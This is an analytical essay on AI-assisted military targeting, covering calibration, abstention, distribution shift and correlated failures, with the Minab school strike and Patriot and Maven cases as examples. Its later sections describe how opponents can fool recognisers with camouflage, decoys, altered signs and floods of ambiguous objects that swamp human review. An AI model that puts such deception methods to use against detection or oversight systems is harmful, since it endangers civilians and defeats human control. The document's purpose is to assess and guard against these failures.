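A strike can count as accurate even when the target was misjudged. On 28 February 2026 a US Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under the age of 12. Air Force Times reported that sources briefed on preliminary findings had told CNN that US Central Command used outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified it as a target, but by late March they had received no official explanation. Former military officials blamed people, not AI. If the preliminary findings are right, the missile went where its operators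 sent it, so a tally of hits would record the strike as a success, and an image recogniser that labelled the site as a building would also have been correct.

### What governments do not publish

No government appears to publish the share of software-proposed targets that turned out to be harmless. Governments also don't appear to publish the number of proposals people rejected, the number of real threats the software missed, or the rate of false alarms per hour or per square kilometre in use.

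Secrecy explains part of this. Kraus writes that Maven's budget is classified and that journalists have been unable to learn about it through freedom-of-information requests since soon after 2018. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study of how the Army developed the platform, withholds details of a system still in operation. The caution has a reasonable basis, since an enemy who knew exactly which conditions made the software fail could exploit them. That argument is much weaker for an overall count of mistaken strikes, because an enemy could learn little from it about how to avoid detection.

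Other figures may not exist even in secret. In February 2024, US airstrikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official later boasted that AI had helped to identify targets for the strikes. But when The Independent investigated with the monitoring group Airwars for *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had played a part. Hehir's *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) reports that the US defence department also said it could not determine this. Al-Rawi may have been a bystander near a correctly chosen target, so his death doesn't prove that any software erred. But a military that cannot tell which strikes involved AI cannot calculate how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that the department had done only limited work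 to identify and understand AI errors systematically.

University research has not filled the gap. In *Trust or Bust* (2024), Cools and Maathuis searched five scientific databases for work on trust in autonomous weapons and selected 45 articles from more than 10,000 results. Most are position papers, and none has the stated aim of measuring how often a weapon misidentifies its targets. The review states that AI is worse than people at recognising objects in complex surroundings, but it cites only one article for this, from 2023 or earlier, which is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

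The missing error rates matter more as the number of strikes grows. The United States hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days and relied on Maven to identify the most important ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Each percentage point of error would mean about 130 wrongly chosen targets. Finding them requires investigating who was at each site and why the military attacked it. Air Force Times reports that the Pentagon cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one in early 2026.

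## Can the system's stated confidence be trusted?

An error rate describes a system's past performance over many cases, but the threshold rule requires the probability that one track is a threat. The system has to supply that probability, and if it is wrong, a correctly chosen threshold can still lead to bad decisions.

Suppose a false engagement is ten times as bad as a miss, so the system should engage only when the probability that a track is a threat is above 91%. It reports 95% confidence for each of 100 tracks, but only 75 are threats. If a miss counts as 1 unit of harm and a false engagement as 10, engaging all 100 causes 250 units of harm, because 25 of them are not threats. Holding fire on all of them would have caused 75.

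### What calibration measures

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the tracks it gives a 70% chance of being a threat, 70% should be threats. Testers check this by grouping labelled cases by stated probability. The figures below are invented.

| Stated probability of a threat | Tracks | Real threats | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0 points |
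| 30% | 200 | 40 | 20% | 10 points |
| 70% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 20 points |
| 95% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = (600 × 0 + 200 × 10 + 100 × 20 + 100 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = 6 points.

Researchers often calculate it for whichever answer the system chose, comparing its confidence in that answer with the share of answers that were correct.

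For a weapon, calibration error near the firing threshold matters far more than the average. Here the error is 20 points in the only group the system would fire at. The average is only six points because most tracks are obviously harmless and the system handles those well. Adding 10,000 more harmless-looking tracks, correctly rated at 5%, would lower the expected calibration error (ECE) to about half a point without making any engagement safer.

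Calibration can also hide differences within a group. If engineers corrected the top group's figure to 75%, it would be right on average. But half of those tracks might be over open sea, where 98% are threats, and half near an airfield, where 52% are. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) notes that calibration controls averages but not individual probabilities.

### Calibration and ranking

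A system that reported a 19.5% probability of threat for every track in the table would be perfectly calibrated, since 195 of the 1,000 are threats. It would also be useless, because it could not distinguish threats from other tracks. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a system makes that distinction, and for this system it would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

The system in the table ranks tracks fairly well, with an area of 0.84. Replacing its stated confidences of 30%, 70% and 95% with the observed rates of 20%, 50% and 75% fixes the calibration but leaves the area at 0.84, because the tracks stay in the same order. With a threshold of 0.91, the corrected system never fires, because its highest confidence is now 75%. Holding fire is right given its evidence, and only better evidence could change that.

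Calibration and ranking therefore need separate tests. Poor calibration is often easy to fix if the system ranks its judgments well, but adjusting the confidence scores can't fix a poor ranking.

### Training and correcting the estimate

A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the truth is known. It is proper if a forecaster expects the lowest penalty by reporting the probability it actually holds. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a threat counts as 1 and a harmless object as 0. If the real chance of a threat is q and the system reports p, the expected penalty is

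q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²,

which is lowest when p = q. With q = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21 and reporting 1 gives 0.30. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, reporting 0.7 would cost 0.42 and reporting 1 only 0.30, so training would push the system to exaggerate.

Most networks train on a proper scoring rule, usually the logarithmic one, which penalises a forecast by −log of the probability it gave to the correct label. Yet *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that modern networks were poorly calibrated, and that their calibration got worse even as their classification improved. A likely reason is that a large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly. The rule then rewards near-certainty about those examples, and the network carries that confidence over to new images. The rule also scores forecasts against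 the labels given, even if those labels are wrong. If analysts had labelled police officers as militants, even a perfectly calibrated system would report only the chance that an analyst would apply that label.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a network's stated confidence after training. The network produces a raw number for each label, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Engineers divide all the logits by one number, the temperature, and choose the value that best fits labelled cases they kept out of training. With two labels, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. Confidence of 98% (49 to 1) falls to 87.5% (7 to 1), and 90% falls to 75%. The more likely label stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

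Temperature scaling works if the network is overconfident in both directions, but the system in the table exaggerates only danger. A temperature above 1 would correctly lower its 95% and wrongly raise its 30%, which is already too high, towards 50%. Isotonic regression fits a rising series of steps to the data, so it could map 30% to 20% and 95% to 75%, but it needs more labelled cases to do so reliably. Both methods assume that the labelled cases resemble those the system will encounter in use.

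An ensemble is a group of networks whose probabilities engineers average. The networks are typically trained on the same data from different random starting points. If one is wildly confident about an odd radar return, the others may moderate the average. How much the networks disagree is also informative. Five networks that all report 50% suggest an ambiguous case, while five that range from 5% to 95% suggest an object unlike anything in the training data. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an automated prescriber should list the options when a case is ambiguous and recommend nothing when it is unfamiliar.

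An ensemble helps only to the extent that its models make different mistakes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight configurations of the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic. All eight agreed on about three quarters of the questions. Keeping only those questions raised the main configuration's accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, from 69.6% to 79.0%, but the shared answer still differed from the human label on 191 of them. Separately trained networks may be more independent than eight configurations of one model, but they usually learn from the same labels and would share any mistakes in them.

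### Declining to decide

In selective prediction, the system decides only the cases it is most confident about and leaves the rest. Researchers plot its error rate on the decided cases, called the risk, against the share of cases it decides, called the coverage. The system's confidence scores must rank cases well by how likely it is to be right, but they don't have to be calibrated probabilities, because engineers can test on labelled cases to find the cut-off that gives an acceptable error rate.

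The benefit of letting a system decline cases depends on which cases it declines. Suppose a system would make 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and may decline 200 of them. If 80 of those 200 would have been errors, 20 errors remain among 800 decisions, a rate of 2.5%. If it declines at random, it removes about 20 errors and the rate stays at about 10%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) calls the share of declined cases that would have been wrong the rejection precision, which is 40% in the first scenario and about 10% in the second.

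Conformal prediction goes further and offers a mathematical guarantee, which holds even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated. It works as follows for a system that labels each track "threat" or "harmless", with a permitted error rate α of 10%:

1. Engineers collect 999 labelled tracks that the network did not train on.
2. For each track, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad mistake.
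3. They sort the scores and take the 900th lowest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new track, the system outputs every label whose score is at or below the cut-off, which here means every label with a probability of at least 35%.

If the network gives a new track an 80% chance of being a threat, the system outputs only "threat". At 50%, it outputs both labels, which amounts to abstaining. At 20%, it outputs only "harmless".

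The guarantee is

P(the correct label is in the output) ≥ 1 − α.

The 90% guarantee requires the new track and the 999 others to be exchangeable, meaning that the 1,000 tracks were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new track's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 lowest. The proof requires no assumptions about the network.

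The 90% is an average over all the sets of calibration tracks that the engineers might have collected and all the new tracks that might arrive. For the 999 they collected, the true figure will usually be between 88% and 92%. The guarantee does not mean that each individual track, or each type of track, has a 90% chance of a correct output. If one track in 4,001 is hostile, the system could leave out the correct label for every hostile track and still easily meet the guarantee.

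Engineers can calculate separate cut-offs for threats and harmless objects, which gives a guarantee for each group. But a 99% guarantee for threats needs at least 99 labelled threats. With fewer, the system can meet that guarantee only by including "threat" in every output. The nine missiles that Patriot engaged in Iraq would support a guarantee of 90% at most. A thousand video frames of the same three trucks would not help much, because frames from one flight are not exchangeable with frames from a new one.

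Separate guarantees still do not ensure precision, the share of tracks labelled "threat" that are real threats. Where threats are as rare as they were over Iraq, most of the tracks with that label could be harmless.

### Keeping the estimate separate from the decision

Designers who think a miss is worse than a false alarm often build this into the training by giving errors on real threats a heavier penalty. With the logarithmic rule and a weight of w on threats, the report that minimises the expected penalty is no longer the real probability q. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, give the general formula, which for two labels is

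reported probability = w × q ÷ (w × q + 1 − q).

If a system is trained to treat a miss as w times as bad as a false engagement, the odds it reports are w times the real odds. For a ship's gun whose designers consider a miss ten times as bad, an object with a real 9% chance of being a missile, or odds of 1 to 10, is reported as 50%. That number helps in deciding whether to fire, but it is not the probability that the object is a missile.

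The designers can train without weights and fire above 9%, or train with weights and fire above 50%. Both options are correct, and they lead to the same decisions if the network learns equally well either way. But if the designers train with weights and also lower the threshold to 9%, they count the ratio twice. A reported 9% is odds of 1 to 10, which corresponds to real odds of 1 to 100, so the gun would fire at anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a missile. This treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a false engagement, when the designers meant to treat it as ten times as bad. If one team trains the network and another sets the threshold, neither may notice the error.

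If the weight w is known, anyone can undo its effect by dividing the reported odds by w. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) recovers the original likelihoods in a similar way and tests the method on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays.

Weighting can also make a network learn less. Autor and colleagues trained X-ray classifiers with errors on pneumonia counting 99 times as much as others, and compared them with classifiers trained without weights whose outputs they adjusted afterwards. Averaged over five training runs, the weighted penalty was 0.749 for the adjusted classifiers and 0.805 for the weighted ones, where lower is better, and the worst adjusted run beat the best weighted one. Their explanation is that a heavily weighted network can achieve a low penalty by giving almost every image a high probability of pneumonia, so learning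 to tell images apart lowers the penalty only a little further. The gain in final yes-or-no decisions was smaller, at about 6% for pneumonia and zero on average for two of the other three lung and heart conditions they tested.

Some statisticians still prefer to weight the data during training. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) aims for a net improvement in standard performance measures, but states that correcting for rare cases by any method can miscalibrate the predictions.

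Filling the training set with threats has the same effect as weighting them. A network trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks might report a 99% chance that a new track is hostile. Where only one track in 4,001 is hostile, the real probability would be the 2.4% calculated earlier. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that calibrated probabilities make it easy to adjust a decision when the base rate or the consequences of an error change. A commander could then tighten the firing rule when airliners enter the area, without retraining the network.

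Keeping the probability of a threat separate from the cost of missing it also makes mistakes easier to trace. Testers can check a probability against what the objects turned out to be, but they cannot check a score that combines the two in this way. With only the combined score, investigators of a false engagement could not tell whether the system had misread the evidence or had correctly followed a reckless instruction.

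### How language models state their confidence

A language model can state its confidence as a number when asked, or software can infer it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. In small models, the stated number is often nearly useless.

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions and had each state its confidence from 0 to 100%. On average, 91.7% of the stated figures were 95% or higher. Two models never gave a figure below 50% in more than 500 answers. The chance that a correct answer got a higher figure than a wrong one (the area under the curve) ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

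Temperature scaling or isotonic regression cannot fix such a signal. If a model gives 95% confidence for nearly every answer, a correction can lower all those scores to 70%, but it cannot identify which answers are wrong. Cacioli also tried a scale of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Using it reduced most models' accuracy to below 5%, though a different wording might have worked.

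Apple's model for phones and laptops has the same problem. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the version available to app developers on factual questions. Its average stated confidence was 98.8% and its expected calibration error was 70 points, implying it was right less than a third of the time. Its confidence was also slightly worse than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve of 0.47.

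The models do have some information about when they are likely to be wrong. In Cacioli's tests, they stated slightly lower confidence on harder questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that in small models, the spread of the next-word probabilities separates right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does. Pandey and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and measured how much the answers agreed. On trivia, agreement gave an area of 0.75, against 0.53 for stated confidence. Like an ensemble, repeated sampling takes several times the computing, and it fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

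Part of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared four small open models at successive stages of training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by about 9 points when models already trained on example answers were then trained on people's preferences between answers, while accuracy barely changed. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of components inside the models it studied, and found that altering only the ten most important ones improved calibration considerably.

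### Do they abstain when they should?

Even a good internal estimate is useful only if the model acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that some larger models do. The researchers gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. The models tended to abstain on questions where their confidence had been low. When the researchers raised Gemma 3 27B's confidence by changing its internal activity, it abstained less often. This is strong evidence that confidence helped cause the decision. The researchers left a fifth model out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the result may not hold for models in general.

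A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer and still fail to follow a set threshold. The same researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, and Moon notes that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%. It should have declined almost none, because each question had four options and a blind guess would have been right 25% of the time.

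Moon tested this more directly with 12 versions of the four small models on 500 trivia questions. The prompt told each model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Abstention depended on the wording of the prompt and hardly at all on the threshold. A tester who tried only one threshold might have mistaken the high abstention rate for caution.

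Training one of the models to follow thresholds did not fix this. After the training, it answered only 1% of questions at a 75% threshold, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share to at least 93%.

Larger penalties for mistakes do not seem to help much either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 and found a negligible effect on how often models abstained, even where their stated confidence was informative. The most advanced models did somewhat better in a case study by Kalai and colleagues that Moon describes. Four of them abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

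Letting a model abstain can reduce its confident errors, but it also reduces how many questions it answers. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini on 532 yes-or-no factual questions. When the model had to answer, it was wrong with a stated confidence of 80% or more on 21.1% of them. When it was allowed to abstain, this fell to 2.8%, but it answered only 42.7% of the questions and still got a quarter of those wrong. If the answers it still gave were the same as before, it would have been wrong on about 44% of the questions it declined, compared with about 36% if it had declined at random. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering less often and sounding less sure, and little from recognising its own mistakes.

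One reason may be how developers compare models. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that four widely used tests give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that answers "I don't know". Ravikumar also cites an earlier benchmark in which extra reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, although that figure comes from only two pairs of models.

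### From trivia to threats

These percentages do not carry over to threat estimates. Most of the models were far smaller than those in current military platforms, and trivia questions have short answers that anyone can check. An image recogniser also produces a confidence score directly instead of describing its confidence in a sentence. This research did not measure how confident models are when they judge whether a vehicle or person is dangerous, and their calibration there could be better or worse.

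Pandey and colleagues asked Apple's model 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that does not exist. It confidently made up an answer to 69% of them and declined or corrected the premise in the rest. A similar problem could arise in targeting if an analyst asked which person in a video is carrying the weapon when none of them is. The three other small models in the test made up answers 7% to 26% of the time, so this failure has to be measured for each model.

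In another of Moon's tests, software outside the model released an answer only if a recalibrated estimate exceeded a chosen threshold. As the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4%, as it should. A targeting system could work the same way, with the language model supplying at most an estimate and ordinary software applying the chosen threshold for firing. That gives control over how often the system acts, but the estimate still has to be right. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the system did worse at a 75% threshold than if it had never answered.

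A small change to the software can alter what a confidence score means. Yorke's eight configurations of GPT-4o had nearly the same accuracy, between 68% and 70%. Yet a rule requiring human review of every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 would have flagged 0.9% of answers in one configuration and 41% in another. An army that rewrote its prompts but kept the old threshold could therefore lose most of its human review without knowing it.

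## What happens when conditions change or an opponent deceives the system?

Rewriting a prompt or moving the system somewhere new can change what a confidence score means. Engineers train and test a system under one set of conditions, but an army may use it in other weather, on other terrain or against equipment that was not in the training or test data. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. It can happen by accident, or an opponent can cause it on purpose.

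### A missile from a new angle

The experimental US Air Force recogniser was right only about 25% of the time in 2021 after a change of sensor. The Air Force first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The software still reported about 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

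The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the mistakes. Simpson also gave no sample size. But if most of the confidence scores were near 90%, a rule requiring 85% confidence would have let nearly all the mistakes through.

Better training data would be hard to get. A carmaker whose software fails to recognize pedestrians at dusk can send out cars to film more of them, but it is hard to photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side. Developers increasingly use artificial images instead, which may differ from real ones in ways that affect the software's performance.

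### Terrain and viewing angle

Researchers have since measured such failures more carefully on radar images. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected by a moving aircraft, and works at night and through cloud. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a set of SAR images of 40 types of civilian vehicle and tested ten recognition methods on it. Guessing at random would be right 2.5% of the time.

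| What changed between training and test | Best of the ten methods | The method that was best with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Angle at which the radar looks down | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Scene (from open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% | 26.4% |

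The last column matters to buyers of these systems because the method that did best on the ordinary test was wrong four times in five in new surroundings, while another method on the list did considerably better.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found that accuracy collapses in new scenes partly because networks learn to associate vehicles with the ground around them. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on what was left, it still identified the correct vehicle type 63.3% of the time. The accuracy of a network trained on whole images fell from 96.8% in familiar scenes to 22.8% in new ones. A network trained only on the vehicles reached 30.8% in new scenes, so removing the background helped, but most of the loss remained.

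Shaya also measured how accuracy fell as the viewing angle moved further from those used in training, while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images at the angle that mattered most. The result might be different with much more data at every angle.

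### Weather, darkness and confidence

Like Maven, object detectors trained on civilian driving scenes did worse in snow. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on scenes from clear days and tested them in bad weather and at night. Average precision fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. The bad-weather pictures came from a different collection than the training pictures, which could have lowered the scores by itself, but the fog pictures came from that collection too and scores on them barely fell.

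The average combines two kinds of failure, missed objects and false detections. One of the better detectors, YOLO11m, found 55% of the people in clear daylight and 36% at night, but about three quarters of its "person" detections were correct in both conditions. For trucks, the share of detections that were correct fell from 67% in daylight to 13% at night. Part of that drop is a base-rate effect, because trucks were about 14 times rarer per image at night. The night images contained only 22 trucks, so the 13% figure is also very uncertain.

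Detectors differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy when conditions change. The expected calibration error, which measures the gap between the two, never exceeded about two points in the three YOLO models. It rose from 20 points in clear weather to 28 in rain for Faster R-CNN, an older design, and from 44 to 58 at night for DETR. A well-calibrated detector can still miss many objects, because this measure covers only the objects it reports. YOLO11m had a calibration error of 1.4 points at night, when it missed nearly two thirds of the people.

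Engineers can sometimes correct a detector's confidence scores without making it better at detecting objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an experiment in which recalibration improved the scores on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. It also notes that engineers usually set thresholds once, on data like the training data, so nothing guarantees the miss rate after conditions change. To recalibrate properly, they need labelled examples from the new conditions, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of the field, calls recalibration without them difficult. An army entering a new country would have few such examples in the first weeks, when it might need them most.

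### New equipment and changed civilian life

New equipment causes a different problem, because a recogniser can only choose among the labels it has. Shaya tested this with a network trained on 40 vehicle types. The training images showed 30 types from a steep angle, but the other ten only from 45 degrees lower. When tested on steep-angle images of those ten, the network identified 9.0% correctly and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30 types. Its accuracy on the ten was higher, at 22.4%, when no type had steep-angle training images. The network seems to have learned that anything seen from the steep angle must be one of the 30 types it had seen from there.

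The vehicles in this test were all civilian, but the result suggests a danger for weapons. Suppose an army collects images of enemy launchers from every angle but images of farm lorries from only a few. The system would then tend to label a lorry seen from an unusual angle as a launcher. If the army instead had lorries from every angle and launchers from only a few, the system would miss launchers. Shaya calls the errors in the test confident, but counted only the labels and published no confidence scores.

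Shaya proposes a simple safeguard. The operator knows the angle from which the radar took an image, so software can compare it with the angle of the nearest example of each candidate vehicle and pass the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This works for a condition that someone can measure, but it wouldn't reveal that a vehicle has a new body or that people have started using it for something else.

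Evidence can look the same as before but mean something different. The phone records that reportedly led Lavender to mark the wrong people might have been accurate, but they became misleading when the phones changed owners. Similarly, lorries driving without lights might be good evidence of an army on the move until the city's residents start to flee at night.

The use of a building can change too. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the wall separating the Minab school from the Revolutionary Guard compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reports. By 2026 the school had its own website. If the preliminary findings are right, the United States attacked the site based on a description that had been wrong for about a decade.

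### Recognising the unfamiliar

A system could abstain if it detected that an input was unlike its training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, or open-set recognition when the input belongs to a class missing from the training data. The simplest method rejects any input whose highest confidence score is below a threshold. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that this method assumes unknown inputs get low scores.

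Autonomous systems often misjudge threats when conditions change or an opponent deceives them. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a study in which neural networks identified images as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, although people see the same images as static or wavy lines. Most classifiers divide 100% of their confidence among the labels they were trained on, so a high score means that one label fits much better than the others, but it may still fit badly.

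More elaborate methods help, but they still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Researchers compare them by keeping some classes out of training, setting the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and counting how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. On four small image collections, three methods in *TriScore* (2026), including the one it proposes, accepted 48% to 50% of unfamiliar inputs on average. The result depends heavily on the images. Six of seven older methods accepted only 9% to 12% of unfamiliar handwritten digits, but well over half of the unfamiliar objects in each set of photographs.

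Suppose a system with the average performance observes 1,000 objects, ten of them unfamiliar. It accepts five of the ten without human review and refers the other five to a person, along with about 50 familiar objects. About one in 11 of the objects the person reviews is therefore unfamiliar.

Unfamiliar objects that closely resemble known ones are harder still. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained a classifier on 50 types of aircraft and tested it on 50 others. Among images of the unseen types that it classified with at least 90% confidence, the ordinary threshold accepted 87% as known aircraft. With a weaker image encoder the share was 48%, although that encoder recognised far fewer of the known aircraft.

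Chen and colleagues reduced the 87% to 7% by also checking whether an image was close enough to real examples of the type the classifier proposed. But the system then rejected 70% of known aircraft, compared with 48% at the ordinary threshold. An air-defence crew could hardly use such a system unless another sensor could quickly identify the rejected aircraft.

Some unfamiliar objects never reach any of these checks because the object detector misses them. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that a detector may give an unknown object a familiar label or ignore it altogether.

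Even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would not prevent every false engagement, because a harmless object can look familiar. The Tornado over Kuwait fitted the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a test for unfamiliar inputs might well not have flagged it. A pickup truck carrying a family and one carrying fighters both look like thousands of others in the training data. The occupants differ in allegiance and intent, which the image may not show. An unfamiliar object may also be harmless. Unfamiliarity is a reason to wait or look again, and a system that counted it as evidence of hostility would endanger anyone with an unusual vehicle.

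### Deception that hides threats and deception that invents them

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists electronic jamming and deliberately altered inputs, alongside natural disturbances such as noise and obstructed views, among the things a recogniser should withstand. Unlike bad weather, an opponent can search for a system's weak points. If a recogniser fails on one test image in 1,000, an opponent who can reproduce that case may make it fail almost every time. An error rate from ordinary tests is therefore a poor guide to performance against deception. The guarantee from conformal prediction also no longer holds, because the new cases no longer resemble those used for calibration.

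An opponent may use camouflage to keep the system from detecting a target. The drone maker Ihor Matviyuk blames camouflage for the targets that automatic targeting misses in Ukraine. An opponent may also use a false identity signal to make a hostile aircraft seem friendly.

An opponent may also want the system to fire at the wrong thing. A decoy, a harmless object made to resemble a target, can draw expensive missiles and reveal where they came from. Deception that makes friendly aircraft or civilians look hostile is worse, because the defender then kills them and takes the blame. False data can also remove a reason to hold fire. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a 2021 UN research institute report on data problems in military systems, gives the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who acted on that rating would not necessarily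 know it was faulty, he says in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*.

Small changes to an image can deceive an autonomous system. Popular Science describes an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a 35 mph speed limit sign, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. A person would probably have noticed something odd about the sign, or about driving that fast there.

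A threshold that guards against one kind of deception can expose the system to the other. In the threshold calculations, the sensor gave harmless objects an average score of 0 and threats an average of 2. If camouflage lowers the average for threats to 1, recall at a threshold of 2 falls from 50% to 16%. Lowering the threshold to 1 restores recall to 50% but raises the false positive rate for ordinary harmless objects from 2.3% to 16%.

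Suppose the opponent also makes some harmless objects look more dangerous, so that they too score 1 on average. At the lowered threshold, half of them set off the alarm. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts that share to 2.3%, but the system then catches only 2.3% of the camouflaged threats. Because the two groups have the same distribution of scores, no threshold can separate them. The designer needs other evidence, preferably from a sensor that works on a different principle. A second sensor may still help less than the calculation for two independent sensors implies, because an opponent can try to fool both.

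An opponent can also exploit abstention. If the system refers every ambiguous object to a person, an opponent can create enough of them to keep every reviewer busy during a real attack. Designers can't fix this by letting the system fire when the review queue is full, because an opponent could then cause a false engagement by filling the queue.

### One fault in every copy

Soldiers can be deceived too, but they do not all have the same weakness. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that autonomous weapons are risky even if each one errs less often than a person, because a software flaw in one is likely to be present in all identical weapons. People are "idiosyncratic", he wrote, and thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

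An average can hide how bad the worst day could be. If 1,000 drones each have a one in 1,000 chance of a false engagement on any given day, the expected number is one a day, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in ten million. If a single shared fault causes all the errors, nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 1,000 drones attack something harmless.

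Scharre reports that a shared software fault shut down all the onboard computer systems on eight US F-22 fighters when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would behave there.

The harm a faulty weapon causes depends on how long it can keep operating before someone stops it. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that its operator has chosen, while the Israeli Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault in recognising targets, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find a wrong one, and its operators might not be able to recall it. Both weapons can strike only once, whereas a reusable drone could keep attacking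 until it ran out of ammunition.

When systems share software, an army can also correct a fault in all of them by changing a program or a rule once, whereas retraining thousands of soldiers takes far longer and works unevenly. After the Patriot shootdowns, the US Army restricted every crew to manual mode against aircraft. Scharre grants that even a fully autonomous weapon could be corrected before its next mission. But somebody has to notice the fault first, which is hard if the drones send back no video. The repair also has to arrive in time, and the correction for Patriot's clock reached Dhahran a day late.

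Scharre's contrast between uniform machines and varied humans is too sharp, because human forces share errors as well. They learn from the same manuals and work from the same intelligence. Patriot crews in 2003 had all learned to engage early and trust the system, and people across USS Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Still, shared training does not produce identical decisions. Stanislav Petrov doubted an alarm that another officer on the same rota might have reported as an attack, whereas a second copy of a program would have made the same decision as the first.

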